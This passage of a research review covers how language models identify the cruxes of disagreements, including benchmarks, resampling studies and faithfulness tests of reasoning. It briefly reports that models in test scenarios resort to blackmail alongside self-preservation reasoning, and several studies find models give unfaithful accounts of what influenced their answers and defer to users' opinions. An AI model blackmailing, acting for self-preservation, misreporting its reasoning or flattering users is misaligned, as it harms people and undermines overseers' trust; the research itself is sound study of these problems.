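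1. Dai and colleagues picked a period of up to 30 days at random while the market was open, and gave the model up to ten news articles from before it began.
2. The model wrote one yes-or-no question that would have an answer within the period and would help to predict the ultimate outcome. It couldn't search the web, and the instructions ruled out repeating the ultimate question with an earlier deadline.
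3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the news to find the answer and the time it became known, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked the time. A comparison with human checks on a sample found 92.6% agreement.
4. Dai and colleagues compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after.

If the price implied a probability of p before the answer and p′ after it, the question scored

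p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

This is zero if the price stays the same and grows the further the price moves in either direction. A question that Sonnet 4.6 couldn't resolve also scored zero, so that models would gain nothing by being vague.

Dai and colleagues couldn't calculate value of information (VOI) directly, because that requires knowing what people would have believed after either answer, and only one answer turns out to be true. But the scores average out to the VOI. For Amir, learning that uniforms reduce class distinctions would score 0.14 bits (his credence in uniforms rises from 0.8 to 0.95), and learning that they don't would score 1.2 bits (it falls to 0.2). Weighted by how likely he thinks each answer is, the average is 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.2, or about 0.35 bits, the same VOI as before. One score can be far from this average, so the benchmark is used to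 rank models, not individual questions.

The results were:

| Question writer | Average score (bits) | 95% confidence interval | Questions with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 92.5% |
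| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 93.9% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | |
| Hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | |

The random-timing figure is what a question would score on average if its answer arrived at a random hour. The hindsight figure comes from looking back and choosing the hour with the biggest price change. No model could reach it in practice, because some of those changes came from surprises or noise.

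A market at 50% would have to move to about 55% to match random timing, 57% to match Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% to match hindsight. The best model's questions were therefore only slightly better than random timing.

Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and with eight models tested, one or two might do so by luck. A strict correction for this would require p < 0.00625, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 don't meet that threshold. The order of the models is also uncertain. When Dai and colleagues tried a second formula, the plain drop in entropy, which has the same long-run average, Claude Opus 4.6 still came first, but GPT-5.4 fell to sixth and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model, rose to fourth.

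There is better evidence that stronger models write better questions in general. The scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of overall ability that combines more than 50 other benchmarks, and at 0.76 with how accurately each model forecast the ultimate questions itself. Both correlations are rough because they are based on only eight models.

### Whether the questions help forecasters

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the questions helped other models forecast the ultimate outcomes. Three models made forecasts first from the news articles alone, then with one of the cruxes and its answer added. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average Brier score (the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better) fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from each of the eight models lowered the score at least slightly.

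Dai and colleagues told the forecasters the answer to the crux before the event in question had happened, which is impossible in real life, to isolate how much the answer helped. The experiment shows that knowing these answers helps, but it does not show that a forecaster would do any better after hearing only the question.

GPT-5.4's cruxes helped forecasters less than one would expect from their score. They improved the Brier score only modestly and did not make forecasters better at ranking events by likelihood. When Dai and colleagues read the cruxes, they found that many of the high-scoring ones concerned public announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market without predicting the final outcome well.

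Another check ignored prices and compared the answers to the cruxes with the final outcomes. Across all eight models, the answer to the crux was yes in 32.4% of cases where the ultimate answer was yes and in 29.5% of cases where it was no, a difference that could easily be chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 43.6% and 32.3%. This check is probably too harsh, because a yes to a good crux can make a yes to the ultimate question less likely. For example, when the ultimate question was whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the group would appeal against a court ruling in its dispute with its label, which would have made a performance less likely.

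### Where the market score goes wrong

The Louvre question shows how much a score can depend on wording. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November, while DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged by then. On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the market probability that some jewels would be returned rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

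This difference matters to someone who wants to bet, because Claude's question is answered sooner. But the two models had nearly the same idea about what the return of the jewels depends on. Llama 3.1 8B asked whether the police would have recovered any of the jewels by 15 November. A yes would surely have moved the market more than an arrest did, but the police had recovered none by then, and the question scored almost nothing.

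Vague questions can also score well by coinciding with big news. Llama 3.3 70B's question about NewJeans was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. On 12 November they announced their return, and the question scored 0.50 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question was whether anyone would officially announce a new group activity, such as a music release or a live performance. This question seems at least as relevant, but it scored 0.0007 bits because the announcement didn't meet its terms.

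Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the crux. Several pieces of news may arrive on the same day, and the benchmark attributes the whole price change to the model's question. This matters most for the 64.2% of cruxes whose answer was no. Usually the event hadn't happened by the deadline, so the 24 hours on either side contained no particular news and the score was mostly noise.

The eight models are no longer the newest, because Dai and colleagues ran the test on markets that had already closed and needed models whose training data ended before the events. Scores correlated with general ability, so current models would probably score higher, but finding out would require a live version of the benchmark.

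Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find the crux between two people. The instructions describe an ideal crux as a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together, but the score depends on how a single market price moves. If an answer moved every trader's estimate by the same amount, the price would move and the question would score well, even though the traders would disagree as much as before, as Amir and Beth do after they learn whether uniforms improve attendance.

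## How well language models predict what their own conclusions depend on

If a chatbot tells Beth that her school should keep its uniform, she might ask what that answer depends on. Answering her looks easier than CruxBench's task of finding what would move a market, because the chatbot only has to describe its own conclusion. To check such descriptions, some researchers sample many answers to the same question and see where they differ. Others change a premise or a reasoning step, rerun the model and see whether its answer changes.

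### Comparing many rollouts

A rollout is one complete answer, with its reasoning, sampled from a language model. Reber and colleagues define a model's crux as a question on which its rollouts disagree and whose answer may have altered their conclusions. In one of their examples, the model is asked whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. How much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the rollouts differ on it, but the airline's cash reserves aren't a crux if every rollout takes the same view of them.

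They compared three ways of finding these cruxes:

- Ask a model beforehand which questions the rollouts will disagree on.
- Take one rollout and have a model list the premises that its forecast relies on.
- Take many rollouts, compare every pair, and list the factual questions on which the two take different sides.

The third method takes the most resources, so the study used its list as the standard and tested whether a method that takes fewer would produce the same cruxes.

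Their main test used forecasts of 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. A model wrote three scouting reports on each team. For each game, nine rollouts each read a different pair of reports, one per team. The model that named cruxes beforehand read all six. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, wrote the forecasts, predicted the cruxes and extracted them. A second test covered 15 events on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with about 30 rollouts per event, each of which searched the web separately.

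Comparing all 36 pairs of the nine rollouts produced about 160 cruxes per game, many of them paraphrases of one another. Reber and colleagues grouped the paraphrases into clusters using a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match. They instructed it to match two cruxes if settling one would necessarily settle the other. For example, "Will oil demand have peaked in ten years?" matches "Will oil demand still be growing in ten years?" They drew 25 cruxes from each list, clustered all 50 together and counted the clusters that contained cruxes from both lists.

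This count is hard to interpret by itself. A crux that resembles no other ends up in a cluster of its own, which can't include cruxes from both lists. If half the clusters are like this, even two lists about the same things can't share more than half of the clusters. So Reber and colleagues kept the clusters as they were and shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. With 25 labels of each kind, the chance that a cluster receives both kinds is zero if it contains one crux, 51% if it contains two and 77% if it contains three. Averaging these chances over all the clusters gives the overlap expected if both lists were random samples from a single pool.

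The table shows how far each cheaper method's cruxes overlapped with those from many rollouts.

| Forecasts | Source of the cruxes | Clusters in common | Expected from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | Asking beforehand | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 59 basketball games | One rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| 15 Metaculus events | Asking beforehand | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| 15 Metaculus events | One rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

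Cruxes named beforehand fell below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. (The shuffled figures for one rollout are lower mainly because a single rollout yields only about 12 cruxes per game and six per event.)

Single rollouts came much closer, but in the basketball games they covered only 28.6% of the discovered cruxes, while a random selection of the same size would have covered 37.8%. On Metaculus, where the clusters were much broader, they covered 83%, about as many as a random selection would have. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many rollouts, but only the basketball results show single rollouts covering fewer cruxes than random selection.

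They also write that models asked beforehand "do worse than a random shuffle". A score below the shuffled figure means that the model's questions tended to differ from the ones its rollouts split on. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, for instance, one of the model's questions was whether free throws would be decisive, but one question that divided its rollouts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The score does not mean that random questions would have done better, since twenty-five questions about volleyball should share no clusters with the discovered cruxes and score zero.

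Vagueness accounts for only part of the difference. Of the discovered cruxes, 91% stated a value, such as a number of turnovers, compared with 32% of those named beforehand. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, 97% stated a value, but the overlap between the two lists stayed at about 17%. The gap narrowed by a third only because the shuffled figure fell. Two random halves of the discovered cruxes overlapped 3.4 times as much as the two lists did, so the discovered cruxes were not too scattered for a list to match.

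### What a split between rollouts shows

The study shows that the rollouts disagreed on these questions, but not that the answers could have changed their conclusions, because nobody changed an answer and reran the forecast. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine rollouts picked the same winner, so their disagreements didn't change the pick, though they may have changed the probability. The result was similar in the other 29 games (16.0% against 40.5%), but many pairs of rollouts agreed on the winner in those games too. As with exam results in the uniform dispute, people can disagree about a question even when the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For example, it is very unlikely that a forecast depended on whether Iowa State forced exactly 23 turnovers in one March game.

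The scoring also counts every crux equally. Suppose a forecast depends mainly on two questions, and the rollouts also split on 20 minor ones. If a model listed only the two main questions, the user would learn most of what they needed to know, but the model would be scored as missing 20 of the 22 cruxes. Reber and colleagues suggest weighting each crux by its value of information but haven't yet done so.

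Comparing rollouts also can't reveal a premise that all of them share. If every rollout relies on the premise that Frontier can keep borrowing, and one of Frontier's creditors doubts it, that premise may well be the crux between the creditor and the model, but the creditor would have to find it some other way.

Some of the mismatch comes from differences in the information each model had. On Metaculus, the larger GPT-5.4 named cruxes from the question alone, while the rollouts also had search results. The rollouts about Frontier discussed the restructuring of Spirit, another budget airline, and a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts. GPT-5.4 could have named these only if it had learned about them in training. The basketball test is fairer because the model was given every report, but rollouts could still split on a fact that appeared in only one report.

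Three other models in the basketball test also fell below their shuffled figures, so the result isn't unique to GPT-5.4 nano. But all the models tested were small by current standards, and the result may not hold for today's strongest models. In a comparison of two models, each predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than the cruxes of the other's forecasts, so the study doesn't show that models are especially bad at predicting their own cruxes.

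### Rerunning the model from one step

To find out whether a conclusion depends on a particular step of reasoning, researchers have to intervene on that step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this one sentence at a time:

1. Stop the model just before the sentence, and let it finish its reasoning 100 times.
2. Stop it just after the sentence, and do the same.
3. From the first group, discard the reruns in which the model wrote much the same sentence anyway.
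4. Measure how much the final answers differ between the two groups.

In one example, the model is asked how many bits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666 in binary. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, making 20. In its 13th sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which leads it to the right answer, 19. (The first 6 takes only three bits, because it is written as 110 without a leading zero.) Accuracy in the reruns fell until that sentence and rose sharply after it. Making the model answer immediately after the sentence would have missed its importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

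Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation.

Readers can't reliably pick out the important steps from the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how each step changed a model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The first check made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that tried to identify the important steps beat a simple baseline, but they made far more errors than random measurement error would explain. This also makes it harder to identify a model's cruxes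 from a single rollout.

A model's stated reason may also have little influence on its decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether the blackmail happened, even though they seem to explain it.

Resampling, like flipping one premise at a time, can miss steps that matter when a conclusion is overdetermined. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet fully handle such cases.

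### Planting a mistake

Researchers can also insert reasoning that the model didn't write. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used a language model to write plausible but flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, then placed it at the start of another model's reasoning and let that model continue. To pass, the model's reasoning had to agree with its answer, both with and without the inserted passage, unless it explained the change. The passage also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of the cases scored. They passed 70% of the time on legal questions, but 28% in maths and 24% in coding.

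A model can fail this test even if its reasoning usually affects its answers. A model that noticed the planted mistake and got the right answer without mentioning it failed because its answer was inconsistent with its stated reasoning. A model that openly rejected the mistake and returned to its original answer also failed under the scoring rule, because its answer hadn't changed. A good mathematician might do either, which could explain some of the difference between maths and law.

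This also makes the effect of training hard to interpret. Adding reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards correct answers, to supervised training lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. The extra training may have made the models' answers depend less on their reasoning, or it may have made the models better at recovering from mistakes.

Edits to the text can also overstate how much a model relies on a step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with changes to the model's internal representation of the same step. Measured reliance was 11.4 percentage points higher with text edits, although the answer largely depended on the stated steps by both measures.

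### Checking what the model says it relied on

The most direct way to test a model's account of what its answer depends on is to remove something from the input and compare the effect with that account. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave models input that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made three small models more likely to give that answer, by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

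In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 11 leading models. Each model answered a factual question that came with the user's suggested answer, and finished with a line naming any information it had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had agreed with it but gave that answer in at most one of the four reruns.

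Nine of the 11 models credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference. To account for both kinds of mistake, Zhou and colleagues averaged the share of influential suggestions that a model credited and the share of uninfluential ones that it correctly left out. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50 on this measure. The 11 models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

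People also struggle to say what drives their verdicts, but models are easier to check because they can answer the changed question with no record of their earlier answer. Amir remembers how he voted the first time and may want to look consistent.

Models' explanations contain some useful information. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and language models predict how another model would answer a changed version of a question. Both groups predicted more accurately when they saw that model's explanation of its original answer. The explanation raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at naming a change to the input that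 reverses their prediction.

### Training models to give better accounts

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning that lets others predict what it would do if the input changed. In the main version:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and keep a copy without it.
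2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning about the version with the cue and predicts its answer to the version without.
4. If the simulator is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say how the cue affected it, with up to ten attempts.
5. Training rewards the reasoning that led to a correct prediction and penalises the reasoning that didn't.

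The model may go on deferring to professors. It just has to make clear when it is doing so.

One example is a moral question. A woman ate the doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, and the user asks whether this was really a big deal, adding that they think it wasn't. The model agrees, but when the user gives no opinion, it says that eating the doughnut was a big deal. Its verdict therefore depends on the user's opinion. Before training, the model nevertheless reasoned that taking the doughnut was only a minor offence. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge this morally unacceptable, but that it would go along with the user's opinion.

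This kind of test needs only two answers from the same model, not a correct answer, so it works for moral questions as well as factual ones.

Training greatly improved the match when the cue favoured an answer. In one set of logic problems, the simulator detected 87% of the answers that the cue had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. In another test, training raised a score that combines detections and false alarms by about 35 points more than increasing the model's reasoning effort did.

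The benefits were mostly limited to cues in favour of an answer, for which the combined score rose from 34% to 72%. For cues against an answer, it rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else or replacing "most" with "least". Training improved the simulator's accuracy on these by only about two points, and training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. The general changes are closer to what Beth needs, because she wants to know which premises about uniforms matter, as well as whether the chatbot is flattering her.

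Making a model's reasoning more honest may not make its final answer more honest. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, and its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answer still scored only 0.50. Training on the final line itself, with the reruns used to determine the correct content, raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. But training on users' suggestions alone made the models' accounts of other information, such as search results, less accurate.

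In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a wider range of changes. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in answers to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 predicted that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when it would actually return numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's conclusion depended on the misleading names of the function's two inputs. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

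Karvonen and colleagues then trained other models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including tests with cues not seen in training, like the Stanford professor. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what would happen, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

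The improved predictions may not come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a second model on the same data about the first, the second model predicted the first's behaviour equally well. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some evidence for introspection. As a trained model's behaviour drifted, its predictions changed to follow the new behaviour, although the training data still described the old behaviour.

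*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another study, in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights, so that common sense couldn't reveal them. The models' reports of those weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, rising to 0.74 and 0.75 after training on accurate reports. But the models could have learned facts about their own preferences without observing how they made each choice. A user may not care how a chatbot produces an accurate report of what its answer depends on, but has no special reason to ask that chatbot if a second model can predict this equally well.

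## Checking a proposed crux independently

If one chatbot tells Amir and Beth what their dispute depends on and a second chatbot agrees, the two opinions may not be independent, because they may come from the same training data. To find out whether the chatbots are right, the governors need a check that doesn't rely on another opinion.

### Five checks

"It hinges on P" can mean that an argument needs P, that one person would change their mind without it, that learning about P would shift someone's credence, or that both parties would change sides. The available checks establish different things:

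| Check | What a pass shows | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a dispute and have a program compute its crux | The argument needs P, and the invented parties would change sides over it | Little per dispute, once someone has written the program | Real people don't come with a complete list of premises and rules |
| Ask the actual parties to flip P | One party would change sides, or both would | A conversation with each party | People may not accept the supposition, or may mispredict themselves |
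| Wait for an event that settles P | Credences moved when people learned about P | Weeks or years of waiting | Other news may have moved them, and we only ever see one answer |
| Compare many samples from a model | The model's answers differ about P | Many runs and far more comparisons | The conclusion may not depend on P, and a premise that every sample shares never shows up |
| Ask expert raters | Experts think the argument needs P | The experts' time | They may all make the same mistake |

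For a live dispute, asking the parties is usually the best choice, because it takes little effort and tests the people whose conclusions are in question. But this is impossible when the parties are dead, as Hume is, and a researcher who wants to test a model on thousands of disputes can't interview everyone involved.

Checking a crux by waiting for an event avoids relying on what people say about themselves, but the result can depend on small differences in the crux's wording. Dai and colleagues found that when two models wrote very similar cruxes for the same prediction market, the answers still differed about a quarter of the time.

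Comparing samples takes a lot of computation. Reber and colleagues calculate that finding paraphrases among the cruxes from nine rollouts takes about 13,000 comparisons per basketball game. With about 30 rollouts, as on Metaculus, the number is about a million per event. Doubling the number of rollouts multiplies the comparisons by roughly 16. Their reranker made this practical, using an estimated 86 times less computation than a language model acting as judge. Even so, nine rollouts didn't produce a complete list, since the number of distinct cruxes in the basketball games was still rising steadily.

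Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics and other fields, with experts' notes on exactly where the flawed ones go wrong. They explain that such notes take so much time and money that most earlier research tested only whether a judge reached the right verdict on a solution. That test misses cases where a judge correctly rejects a bad argument but blames the wrong step.

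Writing down in advance what a good answer should contain can save experts' time. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for moral reasoning. Its criteria can require a response to state any assumption it needs and to identify important considerations that would defeat its conclusion. An automated judge marks each criterion as met or not. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), models wrote their own criteria for 100 of these cases, and the best models captured 89% of the considerations on the human lists. But a response can mention every consideration, including the crux, without identifying which one is the crux.

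Experts can also agree and be wrong. In 1970, a panel of philosophers might well have said that the abortion debate depended on whether the fetus is a person. A model that instead named the premise that a right to life includes a right to use another person's body would have scored badly until 1971, when Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" challenged that premise with the example of a violinist who needs your kidneys to survive.

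### A dispute with a computed crux

To have a right answer to score against, a test writer can invent two people and specify everything relevant that they believe. Suppose Ines thinks that the law should allow doctors to help dying patients end their lives, and Karl thinks that it should not. They reason by the same rules:

1. If some dying patients are in pain that nobody can relieve, there is a strong reason to allow assisted dying.
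2. If some dying patients find their loss of independence unbearable, there is a strong reason to allow it.
3. If there is a strong reason to allow it, doctors may withdraw treatment when a patient asks, and helping a patient to die is morally no worse than withdrawing treatment, then the law should allow it.
4. Otherwise, the law should forbid it.

They have views on five premises. A program flips each premise for each person, applies the rules again and records the new conclusion:

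| Premise | Ines | Karl | Ines after the flip | Karl after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some dying patients are in pain that nobody can relieve | True | False | Allow | Forbid |
| Some dying patients find their loss of independence unbearable | True | True | Allow | Forbid |
| Doctors may withdraw treatment when a patient asks | True | True | Forbid (changed) | Forbid |
| Helping a patient to die is morally no worse than withdrawing treatment | True | False | Forbid (changed) | Allow (changed) |
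| Patients would trust doctors as much as they do now | True | False | Allow | Forbid |

Ines and Karl disagree about pain, but neither conclusion depends on it, because they agree that some patients find their loss of independence unbearable, which gives the same strong reason as pain would. They also disagree about trust, but it isn't part of any rule. Ines's conclusion depends on doctors being allowed to withdraw treatment, but Karl accepts that. The only crux is therefore the comparison between helping a patient to die and withdrawing treatment. It is a double crux because both people would change sides if they changed their minds about it.

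The model taking the test would read all this as ordinary prose, perhaps as a conversation in which Ines and Karl argue mostly about pain. It would then pick the crux from the five premises, and the program would look up its answer in the table. "Pain" would score zero because flipping it doesn't change the conclusion, and so would "whether doctors may withdraw treatment", because nobody disputes it. The test has to restrict answers to the listed premises because "whether doctors may help patients to die" would pass every flip even though it nearly restates the conclusion.

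A model that picked one of the three contested premises at random would be right a third of the time. So the test could also require the model to predict the result of all ten flips, and give credit only if all the predictions are correct. A model that always predicted no change would get seven of the ten right but get no credit.

Now suppose the test writer replaces rule 3 with a different one:

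- The law should allow assisted dying if at least two of these are true: some dying patients are in pain that nobody can relieve, helping a patient to die is no worse than withdrawing treatment, and patients would trust doctors as much as they do now.

Ines believes all three premises, so she still has two after losing any one. Karl believes none, so accepting one isn't enough to change his mind. None of the ten flips changes a conclusion, so the right answer is now that there is no single crux. Flipping any two of the three premises together would change either person's mind, so each of the three pairs is a conjunctive crux.

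The two versions are most useful together. If a model gives the moral comparison as the crux both times, it has probably matched the case to a familiar debate about assisted dying without working through the rules.

The second version needed three contested premises. If two people reason by the same rules, reach opposite conclusions and disagree about only two premises, at least one of those premises must be a crux. Suppose Ines and Karl disagreed only about pain and the moral comparison. If Ines flipped her belief about pain, she would hold the same beliefs as Karl would if he flipped his belief about the comparison. Because they reason by the same rules, they would then reach the same conclusion. Since they started with opposite conclusions, one of the two flips must have changed the conclusion of the person who made it.

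### Published tests that come close

No published test seems to give a model a disagreement between two people and score its answer against a crux computed this way, though several tests include parts of this procedure.

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a program works out which conclusions survive when arguments conflict. In some tasks, the model has to predict which conclusions will change after an update. In others, it has to change the premises or rules so that a conclusion no longer survives, and the program checks the change by running it. Any change that works can earn credit, even if the test's writers never thought of it. To guard against mistakes in their own program, the researchers also scored the answers with a program written by others, and no model's overall score moved by more than 0.1 percentage points.

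The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems. It solved only 57.5% of those that asked where the support for a failed conclusion breaks down and what defeats it, the task closest to finding a crux. With partial credit, its answers to these averaged 93.6 out of 100. However, each problem contains a single set of premises and rules, so there is no disagreement to explain.

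*HyperLogic* also uses computed answers, and some of its hardest questions ask for what this report calls a minimal support set, or for the fewest changes that would make a false conclusion true. Liu and colleagues planted the disagreements in their invented conversations, but didn't compute whether any decision depended on them. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) counts an explanation as valid and non-redundant if its facts are enough to establish a moral violation and every one of them is needed, but again there is only one reasoner.

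Research on explaining a computer's plans to its users involves two sets of beliefs. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) defines the problem as one where the computer's beliefs entail a conclusion and the user's don't. An explanation is a set of the computer's beliefs that would make the user's beliefs entail the conclusion too, once the user has added them and dropped whatever contradicts them. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) gives an efficient way to find the smallest explanations.

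In the first version of the assisted dying case, with Ines in place of the computer and Karl in place of the user, this method would return only the moral comparison. In the second version, it would return any two of the three premises. So the tools for building such a test have existed for years. The test would also need to check what would change Ines's mind, because in research on explanations, only the user is expected to change their mind.

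### What a survey can show

Surveys offer a cheap way to study real disputes, because researchers can ask the same people about a premise and a conclusion. For Pew Research Center's *America’s Abortion Quandary* (2022), 10,441 American adults said how well various statements described their views. One was "Human life begins at conception, so a fetus is a person with rights". The answers closely matched people's views on the law:

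| Abortion should be | Statement fits extremely or very well | Statement fits somewhat well |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 9% | 10% |
| Legal, with some exceptions | 17% | 23% |
| Illegal, with some exceptions | 71% | 20% |
| Illegal in all cases | 93% | 3% |

The table shows that the personhood premise is contested and that people's answers to it predict their conclusions well. This doesn't establish that personhood is the crux, because people might keep their conclusions even if they changed their minds about the fetus. Some may have adopted the premise because it supports a conclusion they already held. Others may have learned both from the same source. The statement fitted the views of 72% of White evangelical Protestants extremely or very well, compared with 3% of atheists, and a church can teach its members about both the fetus and the law.

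The survey is more useful for identifying people for whom a premise is not the crux. A third of those who generally support legal abortion said the statement fitted their views at least somewhat well. Their support can't depend on denying that a fetus is a person, because they don't clearly deny it. Among those who generally oppose legal abortion, 36% would allow it after rape. A fetus conceived through rape is as much a person as any other, and nearly everyone in this group accepted the statement at least somewhat. Many of them must therefore think that personhood alone doesn't settle whether abortion should be legal.

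These inferences depend on how well the question is worded. The statement combines a claim about when life begins with a claim about rights, and someone who accepts only the first might reasonably answer "somewhat". It also matters whether the disputed conclusion is moral or legal. Nearly half of adults (48%) said that abortion is sometimes morally wrong but should still be legal, so a premise could be a crux for their moral view without affecting their view of the law.

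*Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports the same pattern in a survey that used "embryo" instead of "fetus". In that survey, 39% said the statement fitted their views extremely or very well, compared with 38% in 2022. In both years, a third of adults said their views fitted, at least somewhat, both this statement and one saying that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman.

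To find out for whom personhood is the crux, Pew would have to ask people to suppose they were wrong about it, as Gallup did with deterrence. It could also survey the same people for years and see whether those who change their minds about the fetus later change their minds about the law, though a religious conversion could explain both changes.

### Rewarding a model for finding cruxes

If a computer can run a check without human help, the result can also be used as a reward for training a model. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) did something close to this for moral questions, aiming for a model that would ask about missing facts before judging an action. Offering a cup of coffee to a colleague is kind, but offering one to a toddler is irresponsible, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a much better question than "When did you offer it?"

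They trained the model as follows:

1. The model reads a situation and writes a question about it.
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that weakens the usual moral judgement and one that strengthens it.
3. Another model works each answer into the description of the situation.
4. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, gives each version a probability of being bad, OK or good.
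5. The first model earns a reward that grows with the difference between Delphi's two sets of probabilities.

The reward is a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If w is Delphi's set of probabilities after the weakening answer and s is the set after the strengthening answer, it equals

H((w + s)/2) − ½H(w) − ½H(s),

where H is entropy, now calculated over three verdicts instead of two. This is the VOI of a question whose two answers are equally likely. To take a simple case with two verdicts, suppose that Delphi's probability that the coffee was a good idea is 0.9 for a colleague and 0.1 for a toddler. "Who did you offer it to?" then earns 0.53 bits. If the time of day moves the probability only between 0.85 and 0.9, "When did you offer it?" earns 0.004 bits.

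A drawback of treating the two answers as equally likely is that "Was there poison in the coffee?" would earn a large reward, although the answer is almost certainly no.

To test the trained model, Pyatkin and colleagues showed people a situation and a question, and asked them to judge the situation. They then asked whether the person could think of one answer that would support this judgement and another that would reverse it. The table compares the resulting scores with how often an imagined answer reversed Delphi's own verdict:

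| How the question was produced | Human score (0 to 1) | Delphi's verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the reward | 0.44 | 25% |
| Same model without the reward | 0.34 | 21% |
| A "why" question every time | 0.37 | 22% |
| Best of several questions, according to Delphi | 0.35 | 33% |

The reward clearly helped, but the last row shows that a system can rely too heavily on its judge. For the questions in that row, Pyatkin and colleagues generated several per situation and kept the one that most divided Delphi's verdicts. These questions reversed Delphi's verdict most often, yet people rated them little better than questions from the model trained without the reward.

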